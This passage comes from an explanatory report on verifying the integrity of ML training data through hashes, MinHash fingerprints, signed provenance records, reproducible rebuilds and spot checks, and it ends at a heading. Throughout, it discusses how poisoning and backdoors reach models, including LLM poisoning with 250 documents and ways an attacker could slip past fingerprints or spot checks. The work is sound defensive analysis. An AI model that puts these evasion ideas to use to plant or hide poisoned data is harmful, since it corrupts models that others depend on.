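M₁ to Mₖ are the records, h is a hash function, and "mod q" means that the sum starts again from zero when it reaches q. Suppose q is 16 and three records have the hashes 5, 9 and 4. The total is 18, which becomes 2, regardless of the records' order. To remove the second record, the maker subtracts 9 and gets the correct total for the other two. Real hashes are much longer, and the program adds them in separate sections. When the data comes from several suppliers, Sentry keeps a total for each one and compares it with the total that supplier signed.

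Tests of Sentry used the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 and about 40,000 text examples from HellaSwag. When the program loaded 32 examples at a time, checking on an ordinary processor took up 41% of the total data-loading time for the pictures and 76% for the text. With Sentry, it took up 13% and 5%. Checking the signatures of 128 suppliers took another 128 milliseconds. The time needed for checking is therefore no longer a good reason to skip it, at least for small datasets. The tests didn't include a dataset with billions of records.

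The program can compare the total only after loading every record. By then the model has trained on the data once, and if the total is wrong, the developer has to throw that work away. It's also unclear how well Sentry protects labels, since Gan and Ghodsi say the hash of a picture covers its pixels and don't mention including the label.

Sentry assumes that the suppliers are honest and their systems are secure when they sign, so it covers only the period from signing until the data reaches the graphics processor.

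### Fingerprints that measure similarity

Different hashes show that two copies of a dataset differ, but not whether one picture has changed or all of them. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) presents a prototype that estimates how similar two datasets are without needing the data itself. It measures similarity as the number of records that appear in both datasets divided by the number that appear in at least one.

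Datasig compares datasets with a technique called MinHash. It hashes every record, then puts all the hashes through each of 400 scrambling functions and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the probability that two datasets have the same smallest result equals their similarity, so the share of the 400 values that match estimates that similarity. Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5% and tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

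| Datasets compared | True similarity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training set and itself | 100% | 100% |
| Training set and half of it | 50% | 52.5% |
| Training set and test set | 0% | 0% |
| Both sets together and the test set | 14.28% | 13% |

This could help an investigator find out which known dataset a developer used, or whether two models share most of their training data. Trail of Bits also hopes to use it to detect models trained on compromised data. That could work if the investigator already has the fingerprint of a poisoned dataset and the model's training data closely resembles that dataset. But the fingerprint can't reliably distinguish the poisoned version from the clean one.

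If an attacker replaced 75 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, about as many as Turner and colleagues needed for a backdoor, the two versions would still be 99.7% similar. There would be about a 30% chance that all 400 values in the fingerprint stayed the same, and otherwise usually only one or two would differ. The attacker could also compute the fingerprint in advance and try different sets of 75 pictures until one left it unchanged, which would take about three attempts on average.

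## What does a signed record of a dataset's origin prove?

A hash doesn't show how a dataset was produced, so a buyer who wants to check that needs a signed provenance record. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider such a record useful for security only if a protected system writes and signs it during production. They also warn that provenance is difficult to add to existing workflows. In 2024, the details in Google's catalogue included each dataset's name, version, dates, location, owner, contents and SHA-256 hash, but there was no separate entry for who labelled the data.

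### A model record for the road signs

The record below is invented, but the steps and numbers are those of the German road-sign dataset.

| Step and what the record contains | Who signs | How the entry could be false | What could reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording: hash of each video file, with the camera, route and time | Camera operator | The operator stages a scene, or edits the video before hashing it | A camera that signs its own footage, or someone else's video of the same street |
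| Labelling: label, annotator and time for each of the 144,769 images | Each annotator | An annotator chooses a wrong label, or the institute signs in an annotator's name | A second annotator's label, or annotators who keep their own keys and records |
| Selection: hashes of the input and output, script version, and settings such as 30 images per sign | Whoever ran the script | The signer ran a different script or slipped in extra images | Another party runs the named script on the same input |
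| Colour conversion: hashes, software version and settings | Whoever ran the software | The signer used a doctored converter that adds a faint wave | Another party repeats the conversion with a clean copy |
| Split into training and test sets: hashes, script and the starting value for the random choice | Whoever ran the script | The signer tried many starting values until the poisoned images landed in the training set | An outsider chooses the starting value |
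| Release: hash of the finished archive including labels, version and date | The institute | The institute signs different files, or gives a false date | A hash that doesn't match the previous step, or the date in a public log |

Matching hashes connect each step to the next, as they do with in-toto, so a gap between the selection and the colour conversion would show up. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing models early, before an insider can alter them between training and publication.

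Some entries are easy to check. The selection script keeps exactly 30 images of each sign, so the 51,840 images in the finished dataset must show 1,728 signs. Other entries have to be taken on trust. Rerunning the scripts can expose a false statement about processing, but nobody can repeat the original filming on German streets in 2010. If the institute had also bought photographs from someone else and added them to the raw material without saying so, all the signatures would still be valid.

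The record can also be completely true and still describe poisoned data, as it would if someone had put stickers on the signs beforehand.

### Four designs

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 paper by Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft, describes VAMP, an early design for datasets adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and video. The maker hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes into a signed manifest, and adds pointers to the manifests of any earlier datasets it used. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, certifies that the signing key belongs to the maker. The manifest or its hash also goes into a public ledger, which preserves the order in which manifests arrived even if a signer sets its own clock wrong.

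VAMP's main fields cover an object's identity, location, format, origin, copyright and hashes, but not who labelled it. Stokes and colleagues took these fields almost unchanged from the media system. They prefer hashes to programs that search for poison, because those programs miss some attacks and raise false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, since a hash check shows exactly whether data has changed since it was hashed, which is a much narrower question than whether the data is poisoned.

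The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records about photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets. One record can cover a dataset stored in a single file. For a collection of many files, a top-level record lists each file with its hash, and photographs can also have their own records, which the camera may have signed. The guidance also recommends covering the split into training and test data, since an attacker can poison a model by changing the split or even the order of the training examples. Its worked example has only three video files.

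C2PA (2025) says these records show only that the provenance information is well formed and hasn't been tampered with, not that it is true. The records may also have gaps. If someone edits a file without updating its record, a later party can add a new record, and C2PA says a user can still trust the file based on their trust in that last signer. That may be reasonable for a news photograph, but a buyer of training data should be more cautious because the undocumented edit could be the poisoning.

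*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel, relies less on people describing their own work honestly. It runs each step in a trusted execution environment, an area inside a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and can sign a statement of which software ran there. Atlas adds hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, links the statement to those for earlier steps, and stores it in a transparency log. The design treats cloud companies, dataset hosts and even dataset makers as possible attackers. It trusts the hardware, the log's operator and the people who check the records.

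If a cloud company swapped the filtering script for one that adds poison, the statement would show that the wrong software had run. But if the poison was already in the raw data, Atlas would still record that the correct script had processed it. In tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8% to the time or cost of training. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They argued that the design is secure but did not try to poison a dataset to test it. Graphics processors support such statements less well than ordinary processors do.

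The simplest of the four is OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from an open-source security foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of files, which can include datasets, with a hash for each file and one signature over the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so the maker doesn't have to repackage anything, and signers can use Sigstore or a key they already have. In June 2025, the format couldn't yet record where a model's training data came from, though its developers were working on that.

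| Design | What the signatures bind together | Whom the buyer has to trust | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAMP | Data, labels and earlier datasets | The maker and the certificate authority | Who labelled the data |
| C2PA for datasets | Lists of files, and the files' own records | Everyone who signed a record | Whether the statements are true |
| Atlas | Inputs, outputs and software of each step | The hardware, the log and the checkers | Poison in the raw data |
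| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of files | The signer | How the maker produced the files |

Atlas offers the most to a buyer who worries about a dishonest processing company. OpenSSF Model Signing is much easier to adopt, and it is enough for a buyer who already trusts the maker and only worries about delivery.

### Bills of materials

Software companies already publish bills of materials, which list the components in their products. Several of the formats now cover datasets, but most of their fields deal with licences, contents and privacy rather than tampering. *Dataset*, part of version 3.0.1 of the widely used SPDX format, covers how the maker prepared a dataset, its characteristics and how to access it. The only conformance rules it adds require one declared licence and one concluded licence, meaning the one that whoever wrote the list believes applies.

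SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) lists the dataset part among those with updates and says the existing parts will capture more about provenance. ISO is also turning SPDX 3 into an international standard, and its draft includes the dataset part.

CycloneDX, a competing format, can list a dataset as a component with its hashes and owner, and the CycloneDX file can include a signature. Croissant, a format for describing datasets to training programs, has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file. C2PA proposes signing such lists so that any change to the hashes can be detected.

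### Changes, responsibility and recall

Like any signature, a signed record reveals changes made after signing, even if the signer is dishonest. This works for old data too, as long as nobody can forge the signature. People still use the German road-sign dataset more than a decade after its release, so it is reasonable for *Poisoned Acoustics* to propose a signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers.

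A signed record can also help to hold someone responsible. Suppose a buyer finds 75 mislabelled stop signs, and the same annotator signed all of them. The buyer then knows to check that person's images first, which would be about 24,000 if the institute's six annotators shared the work equally. Without separate signatures, all 144,769 images would be suspect.

CoSAI bases its whole approach on treating each signed statement as a claim by a named party. The buyer decides whose claims to believe, and trusts a party less if one of its claims turns out to be false. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. That seems wrong, because a signature on poisoned data would be useful evidence against the seller.

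A seller's name gives buyers little assurance if the seller can abandon it and start again under another. In 2021, Stokes and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to identify the makers of datasets because there were far fewer datasets than pictures and videos online. By June 2026, the public datasets on Hugging Face contained 187 million files, according to *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026).

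The third use is recall, which means finding every model built on a dataset that turns out to be bad. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The Observatory recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. Those models included Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and many models derived from it. Nobody could list them all because no system linked the dataset to the models built on it.

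With complete records, the search would have been straightforward:

1. Look for every model whose record contains the hash of LAION-5B. This finds Stable Diffusion.
2. Look for every model whose record contains the hash of Stable Diffusion. This finds the versions that others fine-tuned.
3. Repeat until no new models turn up.

C2PA's guidance supports this kind of search by having each fine-tuned model's record list its base model and fine-tuning data. But somebody has to collect the records in one place, and if one model's record is missing, the search will miss everything built on that model. A subset of LAION-5B would have a different hash from the full dataset, so a developer who used one would need to record that it came from LAION-5B.

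Copies of a dataset cause the same problem. Ayrey found a working access key for an Amazon cloud account that someone had pasted into a chatbot. The key was in a public dataset of chatbot conversations and in about 18 copies of that dataset.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can't describe how AI models descend from one another, since a model may have several parents. That claim seems too strong for in-toto, whose records can list any number of inputs. They argue more convincingly that companies have reasons to keep quiet about their data, such as licence terms, trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. They suggest signed statements that reveal as little as possible, for example that a model's training data did or didn't include a certain dataset.

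Recall depends much more on complete lists than on signatures. An honest but unsigned list of each model's datasets would have been enough to find most models trained on LAION-5B. Signing the list does not stop a developer from leaving the dataset off it.

### When the seller signs the poison

A seller who poisons a dataset can still sign it. An intruder in the seller's systems may also be able to sign a poisoned dataset, as happened with software packages in the TanStack attack. Cesarano and Monperrus say that attestations of training runs only move the buyer's trust from the file to whoever makes the attestation, and the same is true of datasets.

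Using separate keys for each annotator and each step makes this harder for one person to do alone. CoSAI notes that an attacker who wants to stay hidden then has to compromise several parties. An intruder who takes over the colour-conversion server could still add a faint wave to the pictures, but couldn't produce the labelling or selection signatures for a different set of images. This only works if people control their own keys. A dishonest seller could invent six annotators and sign for all of them. A labelling company with thousands of temporary workers would probably sign on their behalf, so the buyer would have to trust the company.

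Outside witnesses can stop a seller from changing its account of a dataset's origin. C2PA gives an example in which Mallory takes Alice's old video of a riot, removes her signed record and attaches his own to make the video seem recent. A news producer computes a fingerprint of the video and searches for it in a database run by other news organisations. The search finds Alice's record, which has an earlier date, so the producer rejects Mallory's version.

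A buyer of training data could use the same approach to catch someone who resells a doctored copy of a known dataset under a new name. The buyer could also tell if the original seller rewrote its record after a scandal, because the witness would still have the old version. But the approach wouldn't detect data that was poisoned from the start, because the original record would already describe the poisoned data.

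A contract can instead give the seller a financial reason to be honest. The seller promises that it made the data as described, and pays if that turns out to be false. The signed record shows what the seller promised and which files it delivered. This could deter a large labelling company with a reputation and money to lose, but it won't deter an anonymous uploader or a government's intelligence service. The buyer also has to discover the poison before it can claim anything, which may never happen if the poison is a few dozen correctly labelled pictures.

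All these replies work better against a dishonest employee or an intruder than against a dishonest seller. Intruders are a realistic danger. Ayrey's scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face found 237 working tokens with write access to Hugging Face accounts, 70 of them with administrator rights over an organisation. Anyone who found one could have replaced the owner's files under the owner's name. If the owner had signed the files with a key kept elsewhere, users who checked the signatures would have detected the replacements.

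### Practice and law in late 2026

People sign models more often than datasets. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue with OpenSSF Model Signing since March 2025. Dataset signing is mostly limited to plans and early tools. Google (2025) named it as a future goal, CoSAI left it for later, and *From Model to Trust*, a talk at the SciPy conference in July 2025, described how to extend the method to datasets. The October 2025 release of the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), was still labelled "alpha". Intel has published its code for Atlas as Lib.rs' *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025).

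Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads with GPG, an older signing program. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that model developers rarely did so, probably because managing keys is a nuisance and signing slows down uploads. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that found provenance information on the site was often incomplete and rarely signed.

Joint guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 recommends signing the original data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping the history in an append-only ledger. The guidance isn't binding. Sharif submitted a proposal, also non-binding, in 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It would add signed attestations for training data, and cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a language model as one reason.

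The binding rules mostly require developers to disclose information. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and the official template calls for the names of large public datasets. California has required developers of generative AI to post a similar summary since January 2026, including where the data came from, when they collected it and whether they cleaned it. Neither summary has to include a hash or a signature. A developer could name LAION-5B without identifying the version it used and still comply, and an outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered with that copy. The name alone would still be a useful start for a recall.

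The AI Act comes closest to requiring integrity checks in Article 15. Under that article, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data. It doesn't specify which measures to use, so a company could filter its data without signing it. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

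## Can an outsider rebuild a dataset and get the same result?

A signed record is the seller's account of how it made a dataset. An outsider can test that account by repeating the steps and comparing the results, but some steps allow a more exact comparison than others.

| Step | Why two honest runs differ | What an outsider can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Pages change, move or disappear | Nothing exact, unless both parties start from one archived snapshot |
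| Filtering | Missing settings, other software versions, retrained quality filters | The exact output, if the maker publishes the filter itself |
| Removing duplicates | The order of the documents can decide which copy survives | Sorted output, if the maker states which copy to keep |
| Tokenising | A different tokeniser file | The exact output |
| Human labelling | People judge differently, and instructions change | Agreement between the old and new labels |
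| Generating text with a model | Rounding differences and random choices | The exact output, with the same model, a fixed seed and deterministic software |

### From web pages to tokens

Nobody can repeat a web crawl exactly, because the web changes. After five years, only a third of the pictures in Conceptual Captions still had their original hash. Makers of text datasets therefore often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated snapshots. An outsider can download the same snapshot and repeat the later processing steps, but the maker's copy may be incomplete. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open text corpus, notes that a negligible part of the archive may be missing because some downloads kept failing.

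The next step is to extract readable text from each page's code, and the choice of program greatly affects the result. In *AICC* (2025), the same filters left 372 billion tokens after one extraction program and 317 billion after another. A seller who names only the snapshot and the filters hasn't given an outsider enough information to rebuild the dataset.

Simple filters, such as dropping any file with a line of more than 1,000 characters, give everyone the same result. But many pipelines also use a small trained model to score the quality of each document. If an outsider has to retrain that model, some scores will change, and some documents close to the cut-off will be kept instead of dropped, or dropped instead of kept.

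The maker may also change the filter after using the data. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA noticed during training that its filtering had missed advertisements and everyday conversations in some translated text. It filtered the dataset again before release and removed about 10.6% of the tokens. An outsider who rebuilt the released version exactly would still not have the data the model was trained on.

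A pipeline that removes duplicates needs a rule for which copy to keep. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) processed 84 Common Crawl snapshots from newest to oldest, so newer copies survived. Someone who started with the oldest would get a different dataset from the same pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) avoids this ambiguity for near-duplicates by stating that the most recently crawled copy is kept, and its deduplication tool is public. Filtering and deduplication cut the Olmo 3 pipeline's initial 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

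A rule like that is repeatable, but an attacker can exploit it by publishing a slightly altered copy of an old page in the hope that it replaces the original. If it does, every honest rebuilder will make the same replacement.

Large pipelines run on many machines at once, so the order of the documents can vary. Sorting them before hashing solves this, as it does in software builds. The maker should still record the original order, because it can affect training. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a training run in which file order and the number of parallel processes determined which documents the model read.

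Tokenising, which turns text into the numbered pieces a language model reads, is the easiest step to repeat. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) compared nine pairs of tokenisers that developers had published under different names. The two tokenisers in each pair produced identical tokens for 1,012 test sentences in each of five languages. But four of the tokenisers in that audit couldn't turn their tokens back into the original text, so a buyer who received only those tokens couldn't fully recover the text to inspect it.

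### Labelling the data again

Re-deriving labels means giving the same items and instructions to new annotators, who don't see the old labels. They won't agree on everything. Cesarano and Monperrus note that labels depend on the version of the instructions, the group of annotators and the rules for settling disagreements.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would expect from chance:

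κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators sort photographs into two equally common types of sign and agree on 95% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

A high agreement score doesn't rule out poisoning. If 75 of 50,000 labels are malicious, they lower agreement by only 0.15 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. The buyer should instead check whether many of the individual disagreements come from one annotator or involve similar-looking pictures. Even then, relabelling can only find labels that the new annotators consider wrong.

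A rebuild is even harder to judge when the pictures are new as well. Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard picture collections, by imitating the original procedure. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) points out that Recht's team couldn't fully determine how closely the new sets resembled the old ones, so the new pictures may have been harder to classify.

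### Text written by a model

Sellers also use language models to write or rephrase training text. Even if a model always picks the most likely next token, it can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

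Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends on how many requests they are handling together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post that identifies this as the main reason answers to the same prompt vary.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost tied. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server that was handling several at once. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately, because the model was now continuing a different text.

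Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the processor add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it handles. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reports that the method gave identical output in 1,000 runs but slowed the model by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. LMSYS also added a way to repeat random choices from a fixed starting value, or seed, so the text can vary and still be reproducible.

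These modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. They then built their own program, also called Vosti, and used software to check a proof that its output doesn't depend on how it schedules requests. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

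Vosti's guarantee applies to one fixed combination of model, software and hardware, but an outsider may not have the same graphics processors as the seller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that even the number of processors sharing a model can change its output.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made progress on this problem in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* by fixing the order of addition for every type of processor. The layers that do most of the computation then gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA processors in all seven test cases. Other parts of the model could still give different results.

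Embedded dates, an old problem in reproducible builds, also affected the tests. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that continued past midnight used different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to get different answers on different processors.

None of this helps if the outsider can't get the model. Cesarano and Monperrus note that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and users had no way to return to the earlier version. If a seller generated text with a service like this, an outsider can only check that the text hasn't changed since the seller saved it.

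If the model is available but the outsider's hardware is different, replaying the text may work better than generating it again. The outsider gives the model the prompt and the published answer, and checks at each position whether it would have chosen the same next token. Each check starts from the published text, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect later ones. LLM-42 uses a similar replay to keep its own output consistent, and Gond and colleagues say this replay is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating text.

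Regenerating an honest seller's text should produce only a few mismatches, in places where two tokens were nearly tied. If the seller had secretly told the model to love cats, there would probably be many more mismatches, even if the text contained only numbers. Regeneration could therefore be useful against subliminal learning, but this would need testing because the hidden instruction may change only a few of the model's choices.

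### MNIST and LLaMA

Two attempts to rebuild well-known datasets give an idea of how close people get in practice.

Yadav and Bottou rebuilt MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, from the larger NIST collection it came from. The original processing code was lost, but a 1994 paper described the steps in two paragraphs. When they followed its instructions for choosing the digits, they got one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed without mentioning it.

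The description of the image processing was much vaguer and didn't say how to crop or shrink the digits. The researchers made a first version, matched its digits with the real ones, studied the worst matches and adjusted the code. They repeated this until the fifth version. They also had help that a complete outsider wouldn't have. Bottou had joined the original group in 1994, just after it finished the dataset, and they knew of an unusual shrinking method in some old software.

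| Rebuilt MNIST training set | Result |
|---|---|
| Images that lined up with the original | 59,853 of 60,000 |
| Images shifted by one pixel | 147 |
| Largest difference in any pixel, typical image | 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Largest difference in any pixel, worst image | 3 |
| Test error after training on the original / the rebuilt images | 0.82% / 0.81% |

The two versions of the dataset are practically interchangeable for machine learning. But at least three quarters of the images differed in some pixel, so their hashes wouldn't match. A buyer would have to accept small differences, so an attacker could hide any trigger fainter than the tolerance.

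The rebuild also showed that a faint repeating pattern in the dark parts of thick digits came from a harmless defect in the code that shrank the images. The pattern looks a little like the wave that Barni and colleagues used as a trigger, so an inspector who had only the images might have suspected an attack.

Yadav and Bottou kept changing their recipe until it reproduced the released images. That suited their purpose, but someone who rebuilds a suspicious dataset this way could end up copying the tampering into the recipe. For a security check, the seller should finalize the recipe before anyone compares the results.

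Weber and colleagues had a harder job rebuilding the training data for LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta had described each of its seven data sources in about a paragraph and hadn't released the data. The descriptions left out which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used, how it had trained its quality filter and where it had set the cut-off. Weber and colleagues chose five snapshots themselves and set the cut-off so that the result was about the same size as Meta's, which means the similar size is no evidence that the contents match.

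The finished dataset, RedPajama-V1, has about 1.2 trillion tokens. Weber and colleagues couldn't compare it with the original, so they trained models on it. Their model with 7 billion weights scored 4.1 points below Meta's on a standard group of tests. They attribute the gap partly to differences in the data and partly to their older processors, which forced them to train more slowly. The score can't separate these causes, so it is weak evidence of how closely the data matched the original.

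More recent dataset makers publish much more. Of 13 open datasets that Weber and colleagues compared in 2024, 12 came with code, but only two also included the raw data. Common Crawl's archive can supply some of the missing data. Olmo 3 gives an outsider a much better starting point than LLaMA did, though repeating its web processing from the beginning would mean handling 252.6 billion documents.

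### Missing inputs in 714 pipelines

Missing information hampered both rebuilds. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how common such gaps are in projects that use DVC, a tool that records each stage of a data or training pipeline with its command, inputs, settings and outputs. If none of the listed inputs has changed, DVC skips the stage and reuses the old result. That result may be out of date if the stage also depends on something unlisted that has changed.

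This research examined faults that organisations introduce into their own pipelines, not poisoning attacks. The pipelines came from public repositories, many of them course or personal projects, so companies may do better or worse. But an unlisted input is also a problem for an outsider, who won't know to ask for it.

They replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 pipelines and used a program to find out which code and settings each stage really used.

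| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs avoided | Commits that reused an outdated result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the list of inputs, as DVC does | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Also track all code that the stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an unexplained change | 45.3% | 0.4% |

The 3.3% came from 31% of the pipelines. More than half of the stages that ran Python code had at least one unlisted code file, but those files rarely changed by themselves. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of the suspicious commits by hand. In 36, an input really was missing, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result.

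One pipeline calculates house values for property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. Until August 2024, its list of inputs left out the scripts that did the calculations. After somebody corrected a line in the evaluation script in January 2024, DVC would have kept showing the old evaluation. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the list, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

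The researchers then tried to rerun affected stages to see whether the output really changed. They selected 40 cases that looked easy, with all the data in the repository and no need for a network connection or special processors. Only three ran to the end and gave consistent results when repeated. The output had changed in one of the three. In four other cases, two runs of the same version gave different results. One stage worked before the change and failed after it, and the other 32 mostly failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code.

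That is a tiny sample for judging how often outdated results matter, but it is better evidence of how rarely an outsider can rerun an ordinary research pipeline from what its makers published. Most of them probably never intended anyone to try, but a seller who wants to pass such a check can test its instructions first.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tested three automatic checks that decide whether a project may release a new version. They tried nine manipulations, such as editing a failed test result or presenting a result for an older dataset:

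- A check that trusted the pipeline to decide what needed rerunning stopped one.
- A check that mainly verified signatures stopped three. It accepted a genuine signed result for the wrong dataset, and a result that the model's developers had signed for themselves.
- The full check also looked at who had signed, when, and for exactly which files and purpose. It stopped eight.

The ninth manipulation changed an input that wasn't on the list, and all three checks missed it. The full check passed because the files on the list still matched their hashes. The test assumes that the people allowed to sign are honest and keep their keys safe, so it doesn't cover a dishonest seller.

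### How many results to check

An outsider doesn't have to repeat everything. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla give a formula for spot checks. If someone reruns a randomly chosen fraction r of the results, a fault that comes up n times escapes every check with this probability:

(1 − r)ⁿ

The same formula works for individual records, as long as the step treats each record separately. For example, an intruder might change the software that converts the colours of the 51,840 road-sign photographs so that it adds a faint wave to 75 of them. An outsider could check for this by converting some of the raw photographs with a clean copy of the software and comparing the results.

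| Share of photographs converted again | Number of photographs | Chance of missing all 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 520 | 47% |
| 5% | About 2,600 | 2% |
| 10% | About 5,200 | 0.04% |

The seller should publish a hash or Merkle root covering the raw and finished photographs before the outsider chooses which ones to check at random. If the seller knew the choices in advance, it could supply clean versions of those photographs.

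Spot checks are much weaker against attacks that need few examples. A 10% check would miss a single feature-collision image nine times out of ten. If a dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, checking 1.2% of it would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the dataset. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, with 9.7 billion web documents, that would mean checking about 115 million.

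The formula also assumes that rerunning a faulty step always reveals the fault. If rerunning reveals it only with probability q, the chance of escape rises to (1 − rq)ⁿ. q is 1 for a step that repeats exactly, such as the colour conversion, but may be much lower for generated text that varies between runs, where the outsider will also get false alarms. Deduplication is also hard to check because whether a document stays depends on all the others, so the outsider would have to check whole groups of similar documents.

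In the DVC projects, spot-checking 10% of the reused results exposed a fault in only 46% of the affected projects. Correcting each missing input as it came up reduced the number of commits with outdated results by just 22%, because new files kept bringing new omissions. Tracking imported code from the start reduced it by 87%. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore recommend treating a failed spot check as a sign that the whole list of inputs is unreliable. A data buyer should do the same, and convert all the photographs again if one turns out to be altered.

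### When the seller won't show the raw data

Many sellers can't or won't share their raw material because of privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Hatta notes that the Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard for calling an AI system open, allows for this. To meet it, developers must describe their data well enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but they don't have to share the data. An equivalent dataset wouldn't have the same hash as the original, so an outsider couldn't use it to detect a small change to the original.

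Sometimes data is available only to approved people. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* used an NVIDIA dataset that people need NVIDIA's approval to use and can't pass on. To let others reproduce the work, the researchers repeated their main comparisons with an openly available dataset. This tests whether their findings hold up, but doesn't check the NVIDIA dataset.

One solution is an auditor whom both sides trust. The seller publishes the hash of its raw data but shows the data only to the auditor, who inspects it under a confidentiality agreement, reruns the steps and signs a statement about the result. This costs roughly as much as repeating the processing, plus the auditor's time, though spot checks can reduce the cost. But the buyer has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and a seller who pays the auditor may get a more lenient one.

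The seller could also process the data inside secure hardware, as in Atlas, so that no outsider needs to see it. Atlas adds less than 8% overhead, much less than running everything twice, but its tests measured the overhead of training, not of processing a large dataset. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker and know that the program is harmless.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust an auditor or a chip. It proves mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A seller could prove that it ran a published filter on raw data with a certain hash and got exactly the dataset it is selling. The buyer can check the proof quickly, but the seller needs far more computing power to produce it than to run the filter, so it is more realistic for a short script and a small dataset than for billions of web pages. It also can't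 cover the work of human annotators, except by treating their labels as part of the input.

A dishonest seller can get around all three by adding the faint wave to the road-sign photographs before hashing them as its "raw" data. Only the auditor would have a chance of noticing, by looking at the photographs or asking for the original video.

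## Can retraining the model serve as a check on its data?

A developer can misstate which data went into a model. Here, the dataset corresponds to a program's source code, and the trained model to the compiled program. If training always gave the same weights, an outsider could train a model on the published dataset and compare hashes, and a mismatch would expose a developer who had secretly added 250 poisoned documents. By default, though, two training runs on the same data produce different weights.

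### Why two runs differ

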